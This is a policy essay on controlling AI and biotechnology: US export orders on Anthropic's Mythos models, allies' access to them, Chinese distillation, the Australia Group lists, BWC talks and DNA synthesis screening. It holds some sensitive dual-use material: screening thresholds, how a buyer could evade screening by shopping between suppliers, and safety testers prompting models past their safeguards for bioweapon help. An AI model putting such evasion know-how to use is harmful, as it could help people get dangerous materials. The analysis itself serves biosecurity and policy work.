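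France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that he referred directly to the Anthropic order. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, was milder. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and argued that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best ones.

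G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter nine days later, but all the partners he approved were American.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. It sees the effect on foreigners as a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. That is a fair account of the first two weeks, but from 26 June American organisations had Mythos 5 and organisations in allied countries did not.

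The order also undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad, as Brookings argues. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider. Allied governments could complain and invest in their own companies, but they had little to bargain with.

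### Which allies had Mythos

Before the order, Anthropic had been widening allies' access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model with selected defenders. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

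All 14 countries are democracies and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though Anthropic was choosing organisations, not governments. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and required them to meet its security standards. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A private company, in consultation with the US government, had in effect drawn up its own list of trusted foreign recipients.

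| Date in 2026 | Access in the United States | Access in allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for most of the first Glasswing members | Britain's AI Security Institute among the first foreign testers |
| 2 June | More Glasswing members | Glasswing members in more than 15 countries; talks under way with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 off; some early members keep the Preview | Mythos 5 off; ENISA's planned access on hold |
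| 26 June | Mythos 5 back for approved organisations | None to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted, but access still under negotiation |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations | None to Mythos 5.1 |
| 10 September | No change | ENISA confirmed to be testing Mythos 5, but without Mythos 5.1 |

Some members kept access to the Preview because the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One was Dragos, an American industrial-security company, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

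Allies therefore had worse access to the newest model in September, when no export control was in force, than in early June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes part of ENISA's wait to negotiations over the type and scope of its access. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute, which had tested the company's earlier models before release.

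The White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. An informal request like this can block allies' access as effectively as a licence requirement, and there is no order for anyone to challenge in court. British access had improved by October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

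### Distillation by Chinese companies

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

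Anthropic told the US Senate that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million conversations with its models through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon*. That averages about 1,150 conversations per account, which a busy office worker could reach in a few months, so a company that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

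A licence requirement would not stop someone who already lies about who they are. Identity checks and a shared record of suspicious accounts would probably do more. Allies could help with both, since a distiller banned by one provider can move to another.

Sources disagree about how much China gains from distilling American models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique.

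### How long a control on a model lasts

A control on a closed model achieves little once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models.

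The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Both estimates are much shorter than the upper end of Epoch's 2024 range, which was 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Raschka compared open models only with closed ones that the public can use, so a control on a restricted model such as Mythos might stay effective for longer. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months.

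A delay of a few months does little to hold back a rival state that trains its own models, but it can greatly help people defending software. By early June the first Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. A delay gives them time to fix more flaws before attackers can exploit them with a comparable open model.

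But this only helps defenders who have the model. The June order kept Mythos 5 from European organisations, so they could not use it to repair anything during part of the delay. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

Developers can also make an open model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so others can now try to train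 the missing skills back in.

### Whether to restrict open weights

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models can make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud data centres with the right chips. For many of the rest, a downloaded model is the only advanced AI they can run and adapt themselves. If governments restrict downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unofficial copies or to providers outside Western rules, which would leave regulators less able to see what those users do.

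Gomes supports this with evidence of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but not that restrictions leave more risk than free access would.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel emphasise in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall published weights. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness when companies let customers retrain them. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that hosts the retraining can inspect it, refuse it or close the customer's account.

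Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish model weights only after showing that the risks are manageable, and would set stricter conditions for more capable models. Gomes would put more of the safeguards into chips, which could record or limit what people run on them. An international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee these safeguards.

Either plan would need Chinese developers to take part. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026. A ban on American releases would therefore have denied very little to anyone willing to download a Chinese model such as Kimi.

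## Controls on pathogens, laboratory equipment and biological know-how

Supplier countries already have an effective group for controlling the spread of biological weapons, the Australia Group. It agrees common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and it has kept updating them while Russia has blocked major additions under the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the Australia Group's lists suit organisms and machines much better than software, and they barely cover AI.

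### How the Australia Group works

In 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had used nerve agents and sulfur mustard in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients legally from foreign companies. Several countries then introduced export controls on chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers often got around them. In June 1985, Australia brought 15 countries and the European Commission together in Brussels to make the rules more uniform, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

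The group has since grown to 42 countries and the EU. India, the newest member, joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). An applicant must be a party to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and must make, export or tranship listed items. Every existing member must also consent.

Members maintain lists in five categories:

- ingredients for chemical weapons
- chemical plants and equipment, with related technology and software
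- biological equipment, with related technology and software
- human and animal pathogens and toxins
- plant pathogens

Each government issues its own licences and judges the risks for itself, but members tell each other about the sales they refuse. They adopted a "no-undercut" policy in 1993, according to USINFO (2004), a US government information service. If one member refuses to license a listed item because of weapons concerns, another must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The second government can still approve the sale, so the policy is weaker than CoCom's rule but stronger than Wassenaar's.

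Countries can also follow the Australia Group's control lists without joining. To do this formally, as a "unilateral adherent", a government notifies the group's chair and needs nobody's approval. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. Many other countries use the lists without any declaration, and *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) calls the lists de facto international standards. China, Russia, Iran and Brazil are neither members nor adherents.

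### From list to licence

A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes or cells. Vaccine makers need fermenters, and a government producing anthrax would too. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters of at least 20 litres that can grow microbes, or cells for producing viruses or toxins, without releasing airborne droplets.

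If a German company wants to sell a 50-litre fermenter to a vaccine maker in Brazil, the sale would go roughly as follows.

1. The company compares the machine with the EU's control list, which incorporates the Australia Group's entries. The fermenter is over the limit, so it needs a licence.
2. The company tells the German authorities who will use the fermenter, where and for what.
3. Officials assess the buyer and the risk that someone will divert the machine to a weapons programme. If another member has refused essentially the same sale, they consult that government.
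4. If Germany approves the sale, the company can also send the minimum information needed to install, run, maintain and repair the fermenter. The approval does not extend to confidential instructions for growing a listed pathogen.

The list does not include 15-litre fermenters, although ten of them together hold 150 litres. Limits on single computers had the same weakness. The group's experts propose that governments warn companies about bulk orders of small fermenters and about designs that combine them. A company that knows its customer is making weapons needs a licence whatever the fermenter's size.

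The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. There is no equivalent of the 20-litre limit for organisms. A live culture of a listed organism needs a licence whether it came from nature or was built from scratch in a laboratory, but vaccines are exempt.

The list also covers genetic material, including any gene specific to a listed virus. Exporting a tube of DNA that carries one Ebola-specific gene therefore requires a licence, even though the gene alone cannot cause Ebola. A gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus is covered only if it poses a significant health hazard or could make another organism more harmful. These rules apply only to exports, so they do not stop someone from ordering dangerous DNA from a company in their own country.

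### Why the lists still change

The control on peptide synthesizers took just over three years to get from a first American notice to EU law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | The US government asks for public comments on a possible control |
| April 2023 | It proposes the control |
| June 2024 | The Australia Group agrees to it |
| December 2024 | The American rule takes effect |
| November 2025 | The EU adds the machines to its common list |

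Newer machines could build chains of more than 100 amino acids, and most of the protein toxins on the list are longer than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published its early notices partly to inform the Australia Group's discussions, according to its *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). The first notice drew five comments and the second drew none, far fewer than the US proposal on intrusion software received.

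The Australia Group has also tightened its control on machines that make DNA. Its *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covered machines designed to make continuous pieces longer than 1,500 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the threshold was 500 bases, whatever the error rate.

The change matters because, according to the bureau, listed protein toxins average about 300 amino acids, with the exception of one much shorter family. DNA uses three bases to specify each amino acid, so the gene for an average toxin has about:

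300 × 3 = 900 bases

A machine that can make pieces of up to 1,000 bases could produce such a gene in one piece. The 2025 list covers that machine, which the 2022 list did not. Scientists can also join shorter pieces together, so the new limit makes producing the gene harder but not impossible.

Members also do less visible work on the controls. In 2023 they found that they were applying the same limit on toxic-gas detectors differently, and agreed on a common method of measurement. In March 2026 they removed a virus from the pathogen list.

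The strongest explanation for why the group can still do this is that Russia is not a member. The Australia Group decides by consensus, as Wassenaar does, but it is the only one of the four regimes where Russia has no veto. After its June 2026 meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (2026) was also able to issue a statement that Russia would almost certainly have vetoed. It named Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of proliferation concern and condemned the use of chemical weapons.

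Treaties that ban the weapons outright also help, but they explain less. Russia belongs to those treaties too, and it has used its veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group despite a widely shared aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The ban probably matters more among governments that already want to cooperate. None of them can openly defend a sale to a biological weapons programme, and they can approve most sales to hospitals and drug companies. The US government expected the peptide control to require only about 40 more licences a year. In the two-supplier game, each member would therefore lose very little by restricting sales and have little reason to defect. Chip controls cost more because they are meant to stop ordinary commercial sales to China.

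The lists name no country, which probably makes them easier for outsiders to adopt. Kazakhstan, which has close ties to Russia and China, can follow a list of pathogens without publicly taking sides against either. Wassenaar's lists name no country either, so this cannot explain why one group is blocked and the other is not.

### Software, data and advice from AI models

Members updated the lists at their June 2026 meeting, but on AI their statement recorded only a discussion noting "both its benefits and risks". They had also discussed AI at their meeting two years earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024). In August 2025, The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urged Australia to lead on AI-enabled weapons as it had on chemical weapons in 1985.

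The existing lists cover some of what an AI system might contain or produce.

| Item | Does the Australia Group's list cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software designed for a listed DNA synthesizer that can design and build working genes from sequence data | Yes, unless it is publicly available |
| A protein-design model that runs on ordinary computers | No |
| A published genome or dataset | No |
| A company's confidential method for producing a listed virus | Yes, as technology |
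| A chatbot's answer about a listed pathogen | Possibly, if it contains specific production information that is not public |

Software needs a licence only if it is specifically listed. The biological equipment list has one software entry, for programs that work with DNA synthesizers. Members agreed on it in May 2021, and the United States adopted it that October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021). Members could add an entry for protein-design models, but software available without restrictions on sharing is exempt. The new entry would therefore not cover unrestricted open-weight models unless members also changed the exemption.

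Data and advice come under a separate control on technology, which the group defines as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The definition includes spoken instruction and consulting but excludes public information and basic scientific research, so it doesn't cover most academic data. But a company's unpublished measurements of which mutations help a listed virus to spread might count as technology if they were specific enough to help someone produce a more dangerous strain.

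Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that an AI model trained entirely on public texts can combine them into something nobody has published. Under US law, that combination could be controlled information, and giving it to a foreigner could count as an export by the company that developed or runs the model.

Controls on a model's answers have a firmer legal basis than the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because the user receives the information itself and not just access to a model. They would still be hard to enforce through licences, since nobody can apply for a licence for an answer that does not yet exist. In practice, the law mainly gives companies a reason to test their models and block dangerous answers.

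### When export rules get in the way of safety tests

Bloomfield and colleagues, American lawyers, argue that the same rules can obstruct those tests. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and get round its own safeguards, and they record what it produces. Those records may contain controlled information, and many of the best testers are not American.

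An American tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California may have exported them to Britain. Getting a first licence can take a month or more, but companies try to finish testing within weeks. A company still waiting for a licence can delay the model's release, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that some companies will test less instead.

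Two sets of American rules apply, and they differ in how they treat allies. The Commerce Department's dual-use rules let companies share certain biological technology with people from Australia Group countries without a licence. In December 2023 the department also revised its controls on exports of certain pathogens and toxins to members, as part of a package that eased licensing for allies. The State Department's stricter arms rules cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for Australia, Britain and Canada exclude those agents. Discussing with a Canadian colleague how a model might help to weaponise anthrax could therefore require permission.

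American testers risk breaking a US law that forbids Americans to provide services they know may assist the design of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count, but the government has not said so explicitly. They want the government to publish guidance and create a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, use testers from low-risk countries, and keep records that officials can audit.

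OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House in October 2025, listing export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export controls also encourage testing, because a company could be liable if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners. The delay may also be less serious than it appears, because officials can grant permission for several years at a time and the Australia Group exemption already covers many foreign testers. The article does not identify a test that the rules delayed or prevented, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in needing fewer licences.

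The problem is still worth fixing, since the order against Anthropic shut out the company's foreign staff in a similar way. But export controls should protect records of the prompts that got weapons advice out of a model, so the narrow exemption is safer than the general permission OpenAI requested.

### American controls on laboratory instruments

Governments can also try to restrict biological data by controlling the machines that produce it. On 16 January 2025 the US government introduced licences for two types of laboratory instrument. The first is flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells at once. The rule covers those that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or are specially designed to analyse a spectrum of light. The second is certain mass spectrometers designed for "top-down proteomics", the study of whole proteins without first cutting them up.

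The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) argues that the equipment it controls generates data for training AI systems with military uses. Its examples include improving soldiers' performance, linking brains to machines, developing new materials and possibly making biological weapons. Most allies can buy the equipment without a licence, but officials will normally refuse applications for China and Russia. The rule does not cover certain medical devices that American regulators have authorised or exempted.

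The bureau expected the control to add about 1,170 licences a year, 29 times as many as for peptide synthesizers. It imposed this control before asking for comments, whereas for peptide synthesizers it had asked for comments first, then taken the idea to the Australia Group, and then written the rule.

Neither instrument appears on the Australia Group's October 2025 equipment list, and it is unclear whether any American ally has introduced an equivalent control separately. The group may be the wrong forum for such a control, because it exists to prevent chemical and biological weapons and most of the American concerns are about China's wider military strength. The control would fit better under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia could veto it there.

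*New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that China's armed forces have close ties to leading biotechnology companies such as BGI and MGI Tech. It suggests an International Biotechnology Security Forum to coordinate with allies. If allies do not adopt the controls, a Chinese laboratory could try to buy an equivalent instrument from a foreign maker that American law does not cover.

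In *Protect Biotechnology with U.S. Allies and Partners*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, warns that buyers can shop around for the country with the loosest restrictions. It wants Congress to require the State Department to produce a strategy for harmonising controls within a year, including a way to overcome the limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The commission also says that control lists become outdated unless something forces governments to keep revising them.

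The proposal resembles the STRIDE Act's plan for chips, and its account of the problem fits the January 2025 American rule well. But the proposal does not specify what allies would get in return for lost sales. This omission matters more for flow cytometers than for fermenters, because the American rule is meant to block sales to ordinary Chinese laboratories as well as suspected weapons makers.

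### The biological weapons treaty and the dispute over transfers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its membership is much wider than the Australia Group's and includes China, Russia and Iran, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a legally binding protocol that would have added verification. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, and the talks collapsed.

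In 2022 the treaty's members created a working group to try again. It works by consensus on seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. It is also supposed to design two permanent bodies, one to review scientific advances and one to organise assistance. CBW Events (2025), which follows the negotiations from Geneva, recorded that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report.

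By the end of August 2026, delegates had formally or provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates how close they were to success, because the remaining text included the most disputed points and no agreed paragraph binds governments unless they accept the whole report.

The democracies did not negotiate as a bloc. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes several from the United States in August. American diplomats questioned wording on "legally-binding" verification. They also resisted letting non-parties to the treaty, such as the EU, pay into an assistance fund. Every other delegation that spoke in that debate wanted a wider pool of donors.

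#### What exporters owe developing countries

Restrictions on transfers have divided the treaty's members for decades. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries argue that export controls break that promise. *BWC Article X* (2025) reports that, during the protocol talks, some governments called the Australia Group discriminatory. China and others wanted to remove all restrictions on trade between treaty members. There were also proposals for a body that could rule on refused licences.

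Exporting governments reply that they do not block legitimate trade, and that each of them must decide for itself whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. If a government wrongly blocks a sale, the laboratory has no international body to appeal to. But an outside panel would struggle to judge refusals based on secret intelligence, and a ruling in the buyer's favour could force a government to allow a sale to someone it suspects.

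Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, often the most vocal critics, object especially to American sanctions and embargoes, which they say keep out medical supplies. These measures restrict far more than the items on the Australia Group's lists. If the three countries are right, abolishing the lists would not solve most of their problem, and the United States could ease it without weakening controls on pathogens.

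Rich countries can also offer more help. The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, led by the G7, coordinates programmes that help other countries prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The Australia Group welcomed closer ties with it in June 2026. This assistance may give poorer countries a practical reason to adopt good controls, but donors choose what to provide, whereas the critics regard access to technology as a right.

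Such cooperation can itself draw accusations. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and Ukraine denied. *BWC Article X* warns that such accusations could make governments wary of accepting foreign help. The Australia Group and the Global Partnership now work together against disinformation about biological weapons.

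In August, India and Norway led small-group talks on transfers. India was a useful choice because it is in the Australia Group and has long spoken for developing countries. Delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions after the facilitators reworded it to recall what earlier conferences had agreed, but one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open. The new wording made agreement easier but did not settle who may refuse a sale. In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested.

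The working group is due to hold its last session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Some delegates have privately begun to discuss moving the work from the Biological Weapons Convention to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they require. It has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so governments could avoid the argument about transfers, but developing countries would lose the main benefit the Convention offers them in return.

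## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In synthesis screening, a company checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is before it makes or ships synthetic DNA or RNA. Unlike the Australia Group's lists, screening covers domestic orders as well as exports. Most large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but as of 5 December 2026 no law in the United States, the EU, Britain or New Zealand required every supplier to do so.

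### From order to shipment

Customers usually order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want as a string of letters. Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus. A company that screens orders would handle this one roughly as follows, in line with the outline in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, a DNA-company executive.

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company treats the order as a "sequence of concern".
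2. The company checks the customer. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, suggest starting with the customer's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address.
3. Staff review the match. They ask what the laboratory plans to do with the gene, and may contact its biosafety officer.
4. The company makes and ships the DNA, or refuses the order. It can also report a suspicious customer to the authorities.
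5. The company keeps a record of the order, the customer and its decision, so that investigators can trace the DNA later. American rules issued in November 2026 require at least eight years of records, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

A vaccine laboratory that ordered a gene would probably get it after a short delay. A customer with no laboratory who ordered the same gene should not get it, so the decision depends on the customer rather than the sequence. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes checking the customer as the hardest part of the process.

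Benchtop synthesizers complicate screening because they make DNA in the customer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequences. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but only software that controls it can check each job. ChinaTalk notes that these machines cannot yet replace the large suppliers for most purposes.

### A checkpoint between a file and an organism

Making a virus from a genome sequence on a computer requires physical DNA or RNA, and most people who want a long piece have to order it. In 2002 scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus, which showed that a person with the sequence might not need a sample of the virus. Private companies began developing screening software in the following years (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

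Even when a genome or a biology model is freely available online, a supplier can refuse to make the DNA. But screening orders covers only one way to obtain a dangerous organism. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal Science, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that people can alter existing organisms without making their DNA from scratch. Someone could also try to take a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory's collection.

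Screening software works best when an order resembles a known threat. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based systems will miss AI-generated agents over time. Major suppliers have updated their software after researchers found that it could miss some AI-designed proteins. Each company also sees only its own orders, and companies disagree about which sequences are dangerous. Flagging more sequences catches more threats but also delays more legitimate research.

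Newer screening tools try to predict what a DNA sequence does instead of only checking what it looks like. A law that required today's method would soon be out of date, so governments need to keep testing and updating the software.

### How much AI adds to the risk

Much of the recent pressure for mandatory screening comes from fear of AI. The evidence covers two separate dangers: AI could help amateurs make known pathogens, and it could help experts design new ones.

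Hong and colleagues tested the first danger in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the unaided novices finished a task, about two-thirds of the aided novices would have had to finish it for the difference to be statistically significant. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

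The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Incorrect advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, therefore held the novices back, and a more accurate model might help them more.

Models do better in written tests. The Decoder reports in *AI can now coach amateur virologists* that they now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But answering a well-written question is easier than diagnosing a novice's failed experiment from a vague description, so high scores don't contradict the trial's result.

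AI companies also assess their own models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November the company judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. When a company places a model above a threshold, it is saying that it can no longer rule out serious help from the model, which is a weaker claim than that an amateur has succeeded with it.

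The second danger became more concrete in August 2026, when The New York Times reported that scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The viruses kill bacteria and do not infect people. Zakaria and colleagues describe similar experiments in which researchers used Evo, a family of models trained on genomes, to design varied viral genomes and showed that the genomes worked.

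These experiments show that AI can help design a whole working virus, not just a single protein. They do not show that it can do the same for viruses that infect people, or that someone without specialist training could repeat the work. The researchers still had to turn the designs into physical DNA.

Screening works best against amateurs who copy a known pathogen, because the sequences they need are already in the databases. An expert's new design is harder to recognise, and an expert at a respected institution would also pass most customer checks. Better AI advice would make screening more valuable, but the case for screening does not depend on AI having already made amateurs dangerous.

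### Why 80% coverage overstates protection

Companies with about 80% of the world's capacity to make synthetic DNA screen their orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. The figure may be old, because the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* attributes the same percentage to a 2017 estimate by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' own association.

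Counting companies gives a very different result. Zakaria and colleagues cite a map by IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers (fewer than 10%) publicly show that they screen. Both figures could be right, because the largest suppliers are the most likely to screen. Some small suppliers may also screen without saying so publicly.

Suppose ten large suppliers make 80% of all sales and screen perfectly, while 90 small ones make the other 20% and check nothing. A malicious buyer who tried only one supplier, picked at random in proportion to sales, would have a 20% chance of getting the DNA. But a buyer who is refused can keep trying other suppliers until one agrees. If a refusal has no other consequence, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is close to 100%.

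Screening can stop more buyers if companies report the orders they refuse. Suppose that 80% of companies screen, and that the police arrest a buyer after the first refusal. A buyer who cannot tell which companies screen has a 20% chance of success, because the first company they try must be one that does not screen. But a buyer who knows which companies do not screen can go straight to one of them, and the other 80% provide no protection.

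*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets out targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen orders, measured by the number of companies and not their sales. Policies and disclosures should also leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That aim conflicts somewhat with transparency, because a public list of companies that screen also helps a buyer guess which ones do not.

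Companies that screen also make mistakes. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped genetic material from a dangerous virus to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Even if every supplier screened its orders, screening would therefore give limited protection unless someone regularly tested the suppliers.

### Why DNA makers and AI companies want a law

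Screening takes staff time, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away a sale. Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system" and warns that suppliers who skip screening may win business from those that screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes the cost as modest, but says the market still favours companies that avoid it.

This resembles the two-supplier game, except that companies rather than governments face the temptation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that each £1 spent on screening in Britain prevents £3.50 in losses. The supplier pays the £1, but the savings go to the public. A law would remove the advantage of skipping the check, at least among suppliers that must obey it.

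Three of the best-known DNA companies, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, have endorsed an American bill to make screening compulsory, according to Senator Cotton's office. They also have a commercial reason to support it, because large companies that already screen can comply more easily than small competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that rules could entrench the largest firms. It recommends public technical standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers would not have to build their own systems. IBBIS already offers suppliers a basic screening tool.

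In June 2026, the leaders of rival AI companies joined the campaign by signing an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which asked legislators to make screening mandatory for DNA orders and the machines that make DNA. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. AI sceptics and safety organisations also supported the letter, according to GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

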